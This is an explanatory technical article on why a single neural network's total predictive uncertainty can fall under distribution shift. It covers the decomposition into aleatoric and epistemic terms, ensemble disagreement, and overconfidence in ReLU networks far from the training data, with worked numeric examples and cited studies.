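# Why a neural network's total predictive uncertainty can fall under distribution shift

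## What do total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and return a probability for every class. The more evenly the probability is spread over the classes, the higher the classifier's predictive uncertainty. In medicine or driving, where a wrong answer can do harm, a system can use that uncertainty to decide when to hand a case to a person.

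Researchers divide the uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing can tell them the result of the toss in advance. More information can in principle remove epistemic uncertainty, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this information may have to come from a different source than the training data.

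Total uncertainty can fall on unfamiliar inputs in a network trained in the usual way, even though one would expect it to rise because ignorance is greatest there. To explain this, we need exact definitions of total uncertainty and its two parts, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Logits, probabilities and entropy

The last layer of a network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

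pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and their logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling all three doubles the differences and changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

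Confidence is the largest of these probabilities: 0.665 before the doubling and 0.867 after it. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. For two classes, the distribution (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. The entropy is 0.47 bits for (0.9, 0.1) and zero for (1, 0). The maximum entropy for K classes is log₂ K, which is about 3.32 bits for ten classes. In the three-animal example, doubling the logits lowers the entropy from 1.20 bits to 0.64.

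With two classes, confidence determines entropy, but with three or more, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

Neither number measures whether the answer is right. Calibration describes how closely a classifier's confidence matches the frequency of its correct answers. A well-calibrated classifier should be wrong on 20% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, which is the standard test given by Klaß, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift*. A single mistake at high confidence is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration, but such mistakes are easy to find. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier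 got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

### Known classes in a new guise, and unknown classes

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines its two main forms in terms of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), the distribution of labels for a given input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The paper's example is a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under semantic shift, P(y | x) changes, typically because new classes appear, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

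Both forms of shift can affect the same system. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. At night the system still encounters cars but may perform worse, and if it encounters a bicycle, it has no class for it. The paper proposes two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for testing the first form. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruptions to the photographs, and ImageNet-R replaces them with artistic renditions of the same objects. The first form also occurs in handwriting data. In a dataset used by Klaß and colleagues, 119 right-handed and nine left-handed people wrote the same alphabet with a sensor-equipped pen, and the two groups produced different signals for the same letters.

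Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues apply it to both kinds of shift. Work on OOD detection, such as *COOkeD* (2025), applies it only to inputs from unknown classes. It counts the dog in the raincoat as in-distribution because a classifier should recognise it. This work also distinguishes near-OOD inputs, which differ from the training data only in their class, from far-OOD inputs, which also look different.

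This distinction changes how uncertain the classifier should be. The dog in the raincoat belongs to one of the two classes, so the classifier's confidence should match its accuracy on such pictures. The fox belongs to neither, but softmax must still divide a total probability of one between cat and dog, so the best available output is an even split.

### Averaging over several models

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well, and they can give different answers on other inputs. Bayesian statistics keeps track of all of them. It starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w and updates it with the training data D:

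p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The result is the posterior. A narrow posterior means that the data have more or less settled the weights, and a broad one means that they have not. To predict a label y for an input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. In practice, people approximate it with the average p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ of the distributions p₁, …, p_M predicted by M models. These models may be samples from an approximate posterior or members of a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained independently from different random starts. A deep ensemble has no explicit posterior, but Klaß and colleagues place it among the approximate Bayesian methods because its average is used in the same way.

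Averaging predictions hides how much they disagree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The averaged probability of heads is 1/2 for both, so a person who sees only the average cannot tell precise knowledge of a random process from complete ignorance of it. Telling them apart requires the individual predictions.

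### The decomposition

Total uncertainty (TU) is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

TU = H(p̄)

The aleatoric term (AU) reverses the order of the two operations. It takes the entropy of each model's prediction first and then averages:

AU = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The epistemic term (EU) is whatever remains:

EU = TU − AU

Four models and two classes are enough to see how the formulas behave.

| Predictions of the four models | Average | TU (bits) | AU (bits) | EU (bits) |
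|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| two (1, 0), two (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| two (0.9, 0.1), two (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| all four (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, every model gives even odds. The models agree, so the whole bit is aleatoric. In the second row, half the models assign probability 1 to one class and half assign it to the other, so the whole bit is epistemic. The average prediction is the same in both rows. The coin of unknown bias lies in between. Its total is also 1 bit, but its aleatoric term, the average entropy over all possible biases, is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, which leaves an epistemic term of 0.28 bits.

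Why should a difference between two entropies measure doubt about the model? Imagine drawing a set of weights w at random from the models and then drawing a label y from that model's prediction. The mutual information between y and w is the amount by which knowing w reduces the entropy of y:

I(y; w) = H(y) − H(y | w)

TU is H(y), the entropy of the averaged distribution, which is the uncertainty about the label when we don't know which model was drawn. AU is the average of H(pₘ) over the draws, which is the uncertainty that remains on average once we know the model. EU is the difference, TU − AU, and equals the mutual information between the label and the weights. Because mutual information is symmetric, EU is also the average amount by which seeing the true label of x would reduce the uncertainty about the weights.

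EU is never negative, and the reason is the shape of the entropy function. Each class contributes a term −t log₂ t, where t is its probability. The second derivative of that expression is −1/(t ln 2), which is negative for every positive t, so the curve bends downwards everywhere. For such a curve, the value at an average is at least as large as the average of the values. Applying this to each class and adding up gives H(p̄) ≥ (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), or TU ≥ AU, and the two are equal only when all the models predict the same probabilities. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, set out an equivalent form that makes the link with disagreement plainer:

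EU = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ). It measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In the second row of the table, every model's divergence from the average is exactly 1 bit.

EU cannot exceed TU, because AU cannot be negative. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that EU must therefore be low whenever TU is low. With M equally weighted models, EU also cannot exceed log₂ M bits, so it is zero for a single network.

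### Where the decomposition came from

The formula was used earlier to choose which unlabelled examples to send to a human for labelling. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. Calculating that reduction directly requires entropies over a vast parameter space, and a new posterior for every candidate example and every possible label. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could calculate the same quantity from entropies over a handful of labels and a single posterior, which gives exactly TU − AU. The score is high where the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, and they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

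*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used the same difference to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in networks that predict quantities rather than classes. In one experiment, 750 training points lay mostly in three clusters, and the noise varied with the input. Epistemic uncertainty was high where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not single out those regions because it also included the noise.

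Smith and Gal examined the decomposition in image classifiers, where other researchers had already used the epistemic term to detect adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them with high confidence. A detector based on the total alone would raise a false alarm for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, because such a digit produces a high total but a low epistemic term. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still present the decomposition as standard but warn that it is a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

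### True noise in the labels and a model's estimate of it

The name "aleatoric" makes it easy to confuse AU with the true label noise. Let q(y | x) be the true distribution of labels at an input x. The true label noise is its entropy H(q), the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew q exactly. The formula for AU uses only the models' predictions, so at best AU estimates H(q). In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often confuse a model's predictions with the process that generates the data, and point out that the estimate can be highly inaccurate. Schweighofer and colleagues add that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

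In most datasets q can't be observed, because each training image has only one label. CIFAR-10H is an exception because it has "soft" labels, which record how people divided over the class of a small picture. Peterson and colleagues (2019) used these labels to train and test networks in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) discusses one of the pictures, a frog that most people identified but some did not. A majority vote gives the right label but discards the disagreement. Disagreement between people is not quite the same as chance in the label, but it gives evidence of ambiguity that doesn't depend on any model.

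Suppose eight people in ten call a blurred picture a frog and two call it a cat. If those shares are the true probabilities, the label noise is H(0.8, 0.2) = 0.72 bits. For this same picture, a network that outputs (0.98, 0.02) has an aleatoric term of 0.14 bits, and a network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) has an aleatoric term of 1 bit.

Training does move the estimate towards the true probabilities, at least where there are training data. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed label, and its expected value is H(q) + KL(q ‖ p). Only the KL term depends on the prediction p, and it is smallest when p equals q. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) explains that losses with this property reward a learner for reporting the true probabilities. For the blurred frog, the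 average loss is 1.15 bits for the output (0.98, 0.02) and 0.72 bits for the correct output.

Even on familiar kinds of image, ordinary training doesn't fully match a network's probabilities to the way people divide over labels. When Peterson and colleagues gave already trained networks further training, the loss against held-out human labels fell substantially, and it fell most when the further training used human soft labels, so the original probabilities had evidently been a poor match.

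No term of the loss refers to inputs away from the training data, so the network's output there depends on how its learned function happens to extend. Covariate shift leaves q(y | x) unchanged by definition. If a picture's true label noise is 0.72 bits, it stays 0.72 bits however rare such pictures were in training, but the network may estimate it at 0.14 bits. The fox's true label is "fox", with no noise, but the network computes its aleatoric term over only cat and dog, neither of which is correct, so the term does not estimate the true label noise.

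## Why does a single network have no epistemic term, and what follows under shift?

Ordinary training uses maximum likelihood, which means it searches for weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible and keeps one setting of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this yields class probabilities but no information about how far to trust them. In the decomposition, this missing information appears as an epistemic term of zero for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

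### A posterior at a single point

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as Bayesian inference with a very crude posterior. Instead of spreading probability over all the weights that fit the data, it puts everything on one setting ŵ:

p(w | D) ≈ δ(w − ŵ)

The symbol δ stands for the Dirac delta, which is zero everywhere except at ŵ and integrates to one. Inside the averaging integral, it picks out one prediction:

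p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) δ(w − ŵ) dw = p(y | x, ŵ)

The average over models is now the same distribution as the one model's prediction. TU is the entropy of the first and AU is the entropy of the second, so

TU = AU = H(p(y | x, ŵ)) and EU = 0

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes using a single network as a commitment to one hypothesis and, through it, to one distribution over the classes. Any remaining uncertainty is therefore purely aleatoric, whatever the input x.

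Adjusting the output afterwards cannot give a single network an epistemic term. Temperature scaling, for example, improves calibration by dividing all the logits by one constant. This changes the entropy of the prediction, and therefore AU and TU together, but EU stays at zero because there is still only one prediction.

According to Wilson and Izmailov, the crude posterior loses almost nothing if the true posterior is sharply peaked and the plausible weights all give much the same prediction. This can be close to the truth on familiar inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary test images was 0.85 percentage points for a single network and 0.76 for an ensemble of five. Wilson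 and Izmailov also make the stronger claim that neglecting epistemic uncertainty is the fundamental reason modern networks are overconfident. The CIFAR-10 result fits that claim badly, at least for familiar data, because the single network had no epistemic term and its gap was almost as small as the ensemble's.

Keeping only one fitted model loses more information where the data leave the answer open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between red and black training points. They place a new point in a region with no examples. One boundary that fits the training data classifies the point as red, and another classifies it as black. Maximum likelihood returns only one of these boundaries, so the output doesn't reflect the other.

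### How large the term can be

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, tighten the limit of log₂ M bits on the epistemic term by bringing in the number of classes. For M equally weighted models and K classes,

EU ≤ log₂ min(K, M)

The mutual information of two variables, here the label and the choice of model, can't exceed the entropy of either. A label with K possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ K, and a uniform draw from M models has an entropy of exactly log₂ M, so the mutual information is at most the smaller of log₂ K and log₂ M.

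With one model, the epistemic term can be at most log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With five models and ten classes, it can reach log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, for instance when each model is certain of a different class.

### The same zero for knowledge and ignorance

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that it is zero when all belief rests on one distribution. This is reasonable, because someone who knew the true label probabilities exactly would hold such a belief and would have nothing left to learn about them.

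A single network puts all its belief on one setting of the weights, so its epistemic term is zero on every input. This is true both before training, when the weights are random, and after training on a million photographs. The term therefore carries no information about what the network has learned. If the network gives even odds for a fair coin and for a picture of a kind absent from its training data, the formula attributes one bit to label noise in both cases.

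A single network's epistemic term is zero because of how the uncertainty is represented, and a different representation can make it positive. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that compares each input with learned prototypes of the classes. When the prototypes are fixed, all of the classifier's predictive entropy is aleatoric. They replaced each prototype with a probability distribution and left the other weights fixed. The epistemic term is then the mutual information between the label and the prototypes, which can be positive.

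*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports a similar result for classifying Reddit comments by emotion. All its methods shared one frozen language model and differed only in the final layer, which has 21,532 weights. The epistemic term was "structurally" zero with one final layer, but it could be positive with five independently trained layers or thirty samples from an approximate posterior. In both studies, the term covers only the part of the model that varies, so here it excludes any doubt about the frozen language model.

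A single network can have an epistemic term if its output is designed to represent one. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) uses one network, but instead of a single list of class probabilities, the network produces the parameters of a function that rates how plausible each possible list is. The epistemic term is zero in the usual arrangement, where one set of weights gives one list of probabilities.

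### The change under shift

Let x be a familiar input and x′ a shifted one, and write ΔTU for TU(x′) − TU(x), with ΔAU and ΔEU defined in the same way. Because TU = AU + EU at both inputs,

ΔTU = ΔAU + ΔEU

The same equation holds for the averages over two test sets, one familiar and one shifted.

With several models, a fall in the aleatoric term lowers total uncertainty only if the epistemic term rises by less than the aleatoric term falls. A single network has EU = 0 at both inputs, so ΔEU = 0 and

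ΔTU = ΔAU

Any fall in its estimate of the label noise is a fall of the same size in its total uncertainty.

A fall in predictive uncertainty under shift can be correct. Suppose a classifier is trained on blurred photographs and then given sharp ones. The labels of the sharp photographs may be less ambiguous, and if the classifier also makes fewer errors on them, its uncertainty should be lower. The fall is a problem when the error rate does not fall too.

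This matters to any system that uses a threshold to decide which cases a person should see. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, study classifiers that identify industrial parts, where a newly developed part may not belong to any known class. They want the system to pass uncertain cases to a human expert. With a single network, the system can compare only the network's own estimate of label noise with its threshold.

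### Four models and one shifted input

In an example with four models and two classes, all four models predict (0.9, 0.1) on a familiar input. On a shifted input, three predict (0.99, 0.01) and the fourth predicts (0.01, 0.99).

On the familiar input the models agree, so TU and AU are both 0.469 bits and EU is zero.

On the shifted input, each model is nearly certain. The entropy of (0.99, 0.01) is

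−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.081 bits

after rounding, and (0.01, 0.99) has the same entropy because the order of the classes makes no difference. AU is therefore 0.081. The averaged probability of the first class is (3 × 0.99 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.745, which leaves 0.255 for the second, and the entropy of (0.745, 0.255) is 0.819 bits. The epistemic term is the difference, 0.738.

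| | Familiar input | Shifted input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.745, 0.255) | |
| AU (bits) | 0.469 | 0.081 | −0.388 |
| EU (bits) | 0 | 0.738 | +0.738 |
| TU of the four models (bits) | 0.469 | 0.819 | +0.350 |
| TU of any one model alone (bits) | 0.469 | 0.081 | −0.388 |

The last two rows describe the same networks on the same inputs. Under shift, the total uncertainty of the four networks together rises by three quarters, while that of any single network falls by more than four fifths. A system that refers every case above 0.6 bits to a person would refer the shifted input if it used all four networks, but not if it used only one. If the second class is correct, three of the four networks give the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

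Most of the rise comes from the one model that disagrees. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average is 1.875 bits, against 0.359 for each of the others, so it contributes nearly two thirds of the epistemic term. If it had agreed with the other three, the total uncertainty for all four would have been 0.081 bits, no higher than for one network.

Christensen and colleagues analyze the extreme case where every model is completely certain, so AU is zero. Total uncertainty then depends only on how many models predict each class. With four models and two classes, it is 0 bits if all the models agree, 0.811 bits if they split three to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly. The total in the example is close to 0.811 bits. A single completely certain network always has a total uncertainty of 0.

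One can also keep a single network for the predictions and use the other models only as a comparison. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, set out a measure for a chosen network w:

TU(w) = H(p_w) + average of KL(p_w ‖ p_v) over models v from the posterior

The first term is the network's own entropy, as before. The second is its epistemic term, which need not be zero. If the four models stand for the posterior, each of the three that agree has zero divergence from itself and the other two, and a divergence of 6.50 bits from the fourth, for an average of 1.62 bits. This can exceed the 1-bit limit for two classes because that limit applies to divergence from the average prediction, while this measure compares the models in pairs. Each of the three still has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and the other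 1.62 bits can't be computed without the other models, which someone with a single network does not have.

### When some member must become more certain

Arithmetic partly explains the fall in the members' entropies. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general result that follows from the identity above. Suppose an ensemble's epistemic term is higher at x′ than at x by more than δ, while its total uncertainty differs between the two inputs by at most ε. Because AU = TU − EU, the aleatoric term must be lower at x′ by more than δ − ε. That term is the average of the members' entropies, so at least one network in the ensemble must also have an entropy that is lower at x′ by more than δ − ε.

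Suppose, for example, that an ensemble has the same total uncertainty about an ambiguous handwritten digit and a picture of an unknown object, but its epistemic term is 0.5 bits higher for the object. At least one member must then be at least 0.5 bits less uncertain about the object than about the digit. Someone who had trained only that network would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

The result is informative only when δ is larger than ε. If total uncertainty rises by as much as the epistemic term does, the members' entropies may not have changed. The result also guarantees only one such member and does not identify it.

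### A single network's entropy can also rise

A single network's epistemic term is zero before and after the shift, so it can neither offset a fall in the aleatoric term nor cause a fall in the total. Total uncertainty can also rise under shift. If the network's prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the total rises from 0.469 to 0.971 bits. The whole increase appears in the aleatoric term as label noise, even if the real cause is a lack of training data. A threshold on total uncertainty would still catch this input.

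A trained network's predictive entropy can rise or fall under shift. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a problem with one input variable, leaving a gap in the training data in the middle of the input range. All five had high entropy in the ambiguous regions that the training data covered. In the gap, entropy could be low or high, depending on the network and the point. The networks had all learned from the same data, so the data alone did not determine the entropy there.

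Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, holding out three classes from each as unknown. The aleatoric term often separated unknown from known classes better than the epistemic term did, which it could not have done if it usually decreased for unknown classes.

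## What makes a network's confidence rise away from its training data?

Suppose a model with one numerical input, x, and two classes is trained on inputs between −1 and 1, and training sets the difference between the two logits to 2x. The probability of the first class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 1, the edge of the data, the confidence is 0.881 and the entropy is 0.527 bits. At x = 3, well outside the data, the confidence is 0.998 and the entropy is 0.025 bits.

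The model had no training examples at x = 3, so its prediction there comes from extending the line that fitted the data. A confidence of 0.998 would be correct if the labels followed the same formula outside the training range, but the training data can't be used to check this. As in any single network, all of the model's total uncertainty is estimated label noise, and that estimate falls by 95% between the two points.

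### ReLU networks are linear far from the origin

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that almost every such network becomes arbitrarily confident far enough from its training data.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one unchanged. Once we know which units are on and which are off, only multiplications by weights and additions remain, so the logits are

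f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. Another pattern of on and off units gives another V and a. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the input space splits into a finite number of regions with one linear formula in each. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling fit the same description.

Every region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because the region would then contain two points of the ray but not everything between them. Since there are finitely many regions and the ray can enter each only once, it stays in a single region from some α onwards.

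In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. Let k* be the class with the largest product vₖ · x. Its lead over another class l is

α(vₖ* − vₗ) · x + (aₖ* − aₗ)

The first part grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum has one term for each other class. Every term shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1 and the entropy to 0.

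The argument fails if two rows of V are identical, because two classes can then tie for the largest product, and neither outgrows the other. The theorem therefore assumes that V has no identical rows in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, but they know of no way to enforce it during training. The products of different rows can also tie, but a randomly chosen x has zero probability of pointing in a direction where they do.

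A network with two ReLU units shows what the theorem leaves open. Let the difference between its two logits be

2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 2)

Between 0 and 2 only one unit is on, and the logit difference is still 2x. Above 2 both units are on, and the difference is 6 − x. Confidence is 0.982 at x = 2, falls to 0.5 at x = 6, and rises to 0.998 by x = 12, but for the other class. The theorem applies only to the far end of the ray, and confidence can fall a long way before that point. Below zero both units are off, so the two logits have the same slope and the model gives even odds at every x, which is the exception with identical rows.

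### Temperature, distance and normalisation

Temperature scaling can't stop this rise in confidence, because a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant temperature. In the model with a difference of 2x, a temperature of 2 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.998 from x = 3 to x = 6. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the inputs farthest from the training data have the highest confidence.

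Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each bump fades with distance. Far from all the training points every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights cₖₗ of any two classes. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K if

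r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every probability stays between 0.09 and 0.11 at a distance of 2.2 or more. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on the particular function the network computes and is not inherent to classification or softmax.

The theorem also does not cover some deep networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation rescales the internal features of each input, which keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation bounds the logits only on the training data. Even with layer normalisation, the bound may be too loose to limit confidence in practice, because with two classes, a logit 10 higher than the other already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

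### Images can't be arbitrarily far away

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, here 0 to 1. It therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and experiments are needed to test whether confidence also rises within that range.

Hein and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They made 10,000 images of random pixels and searched for the smallest factor that, multiplied by each image, raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

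Most of the multiplied images had pixel values above the valid maximum of 1, so the researchers reset those values to 1. Even with this limit, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the network, still had a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, every original value above 0.12 (about 88% of the values) ends up at the maximum. The CIFAR-10 network was therefore almost certain about the class of nearly white pictures with scattered specks.

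These are unusual pictures, however. Hein and colleagues also measured the mean confidence of the same networks on more ordinary inputs.

| Trained on | Own test images | Other image datasets | Smoothed noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
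| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Every network was less confident on average on other datasets and on smoothed noise than on its own test images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.949 on its test images to 0.800 on SVHN. Confidence should fall here, but the drop is small given that house numbers belong to none of the network's ten classes and equal probability for every class would give a confidence of 0.1.

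A network can also be very confident on individual inputs even when its mean confidence is low. The MNIST network's mean confidence on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs was only 0.492, but its confidence on some of them reached 0.996. Its mean of 0.821 on handwritten letters is less alarming than it looks, because an "o" can be identical to a zero. Even among the letters a to d, which are usually distinct from digits, the ones it classified most confidently happened to resemble digits.

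To make the adversarial noise, the researchers started from smoothed noise and searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel value that raised the confidence as much as possible. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, but all four networks gave them almost full confidence. The CIFAR-10 network gives a randomly chosen adversarial noise image higher confidence than a randomly chosen real test image about 96% of the time. These images are evidence that total uncertainty can fall to almost nothing for inputs close to ordinary noise, but they don't show that a camera would often produce such inputs, because the researchers had to search for them.

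Hein and colleagues then added noise images to every training batch, searched around each one for the variant that produced the highest confidence, and penalised the network's confidence on it. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.112 on adversarial noise and from 0.800 to 0.263 on SVHN, but it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data. Scaling up random images still produced 99.9% confidence, but the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The training pushed the region of high confidence farther out but, as the theorem implies, did not remove it.

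Rashid and colleagues tested the extreme case by multiplying random images by 10,000. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that also passed, the false-acceptance rate. The rate for the scaled images was at least 99.4% for networks trained in the usual way on five datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, the rate was 51.1% on a mixture of other image datasets and ordinary noise. The theorem predicts the high rate for scaled images well, but it gives no figure for inputs at a moderate distance from the training data, where the result depends on what the network learned.

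### Training keeps enlarging the logits

In the opening example the logit difference had a slope of 2, but a steeper slope would lower the usual loss. Suppose the training set has one example of the first class at x = 1 and one of the second class at x = −1. Any positive slope classifies both correctly. A slope of 2 gives a loss of 0.183 bits per example, a slope of 4 gives 0.026 bits, and a slope of 8 would lower the loss further. Raising the slope from 2 to 4 leaves the predictions unchanged but increases confidence everywhere except at x = 0, from 0.881 to 0.982 at x = 1 and from 0.998 to 0.999994 at x = 3.

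Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent makes a linear model's weights grow without limit, while their direction settles down, if the data is separable. Data is separable when a flat boundary can put every training example on the correct side. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step to lower the loss, and no finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data.

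A lead m grows slowly once it is large, because the slope of the loss is then about exp(−m) and each step increases m by an amount proportional to exp(−m). As a result, exp(m) increases at a roughly constant rate, and m grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Moving from a lead of 10 to a lead of 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10 did.

Logits grow in practice even though training ends after a finite time and usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the best solution finite. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and tracked the norm, or magnitude, of the logit vector. The norm increased during training for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN images, which the network never trained on. Scaling up the logits of a correctly classified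 example always lowers its loss, and the same weights produce the logits for all other inputs.

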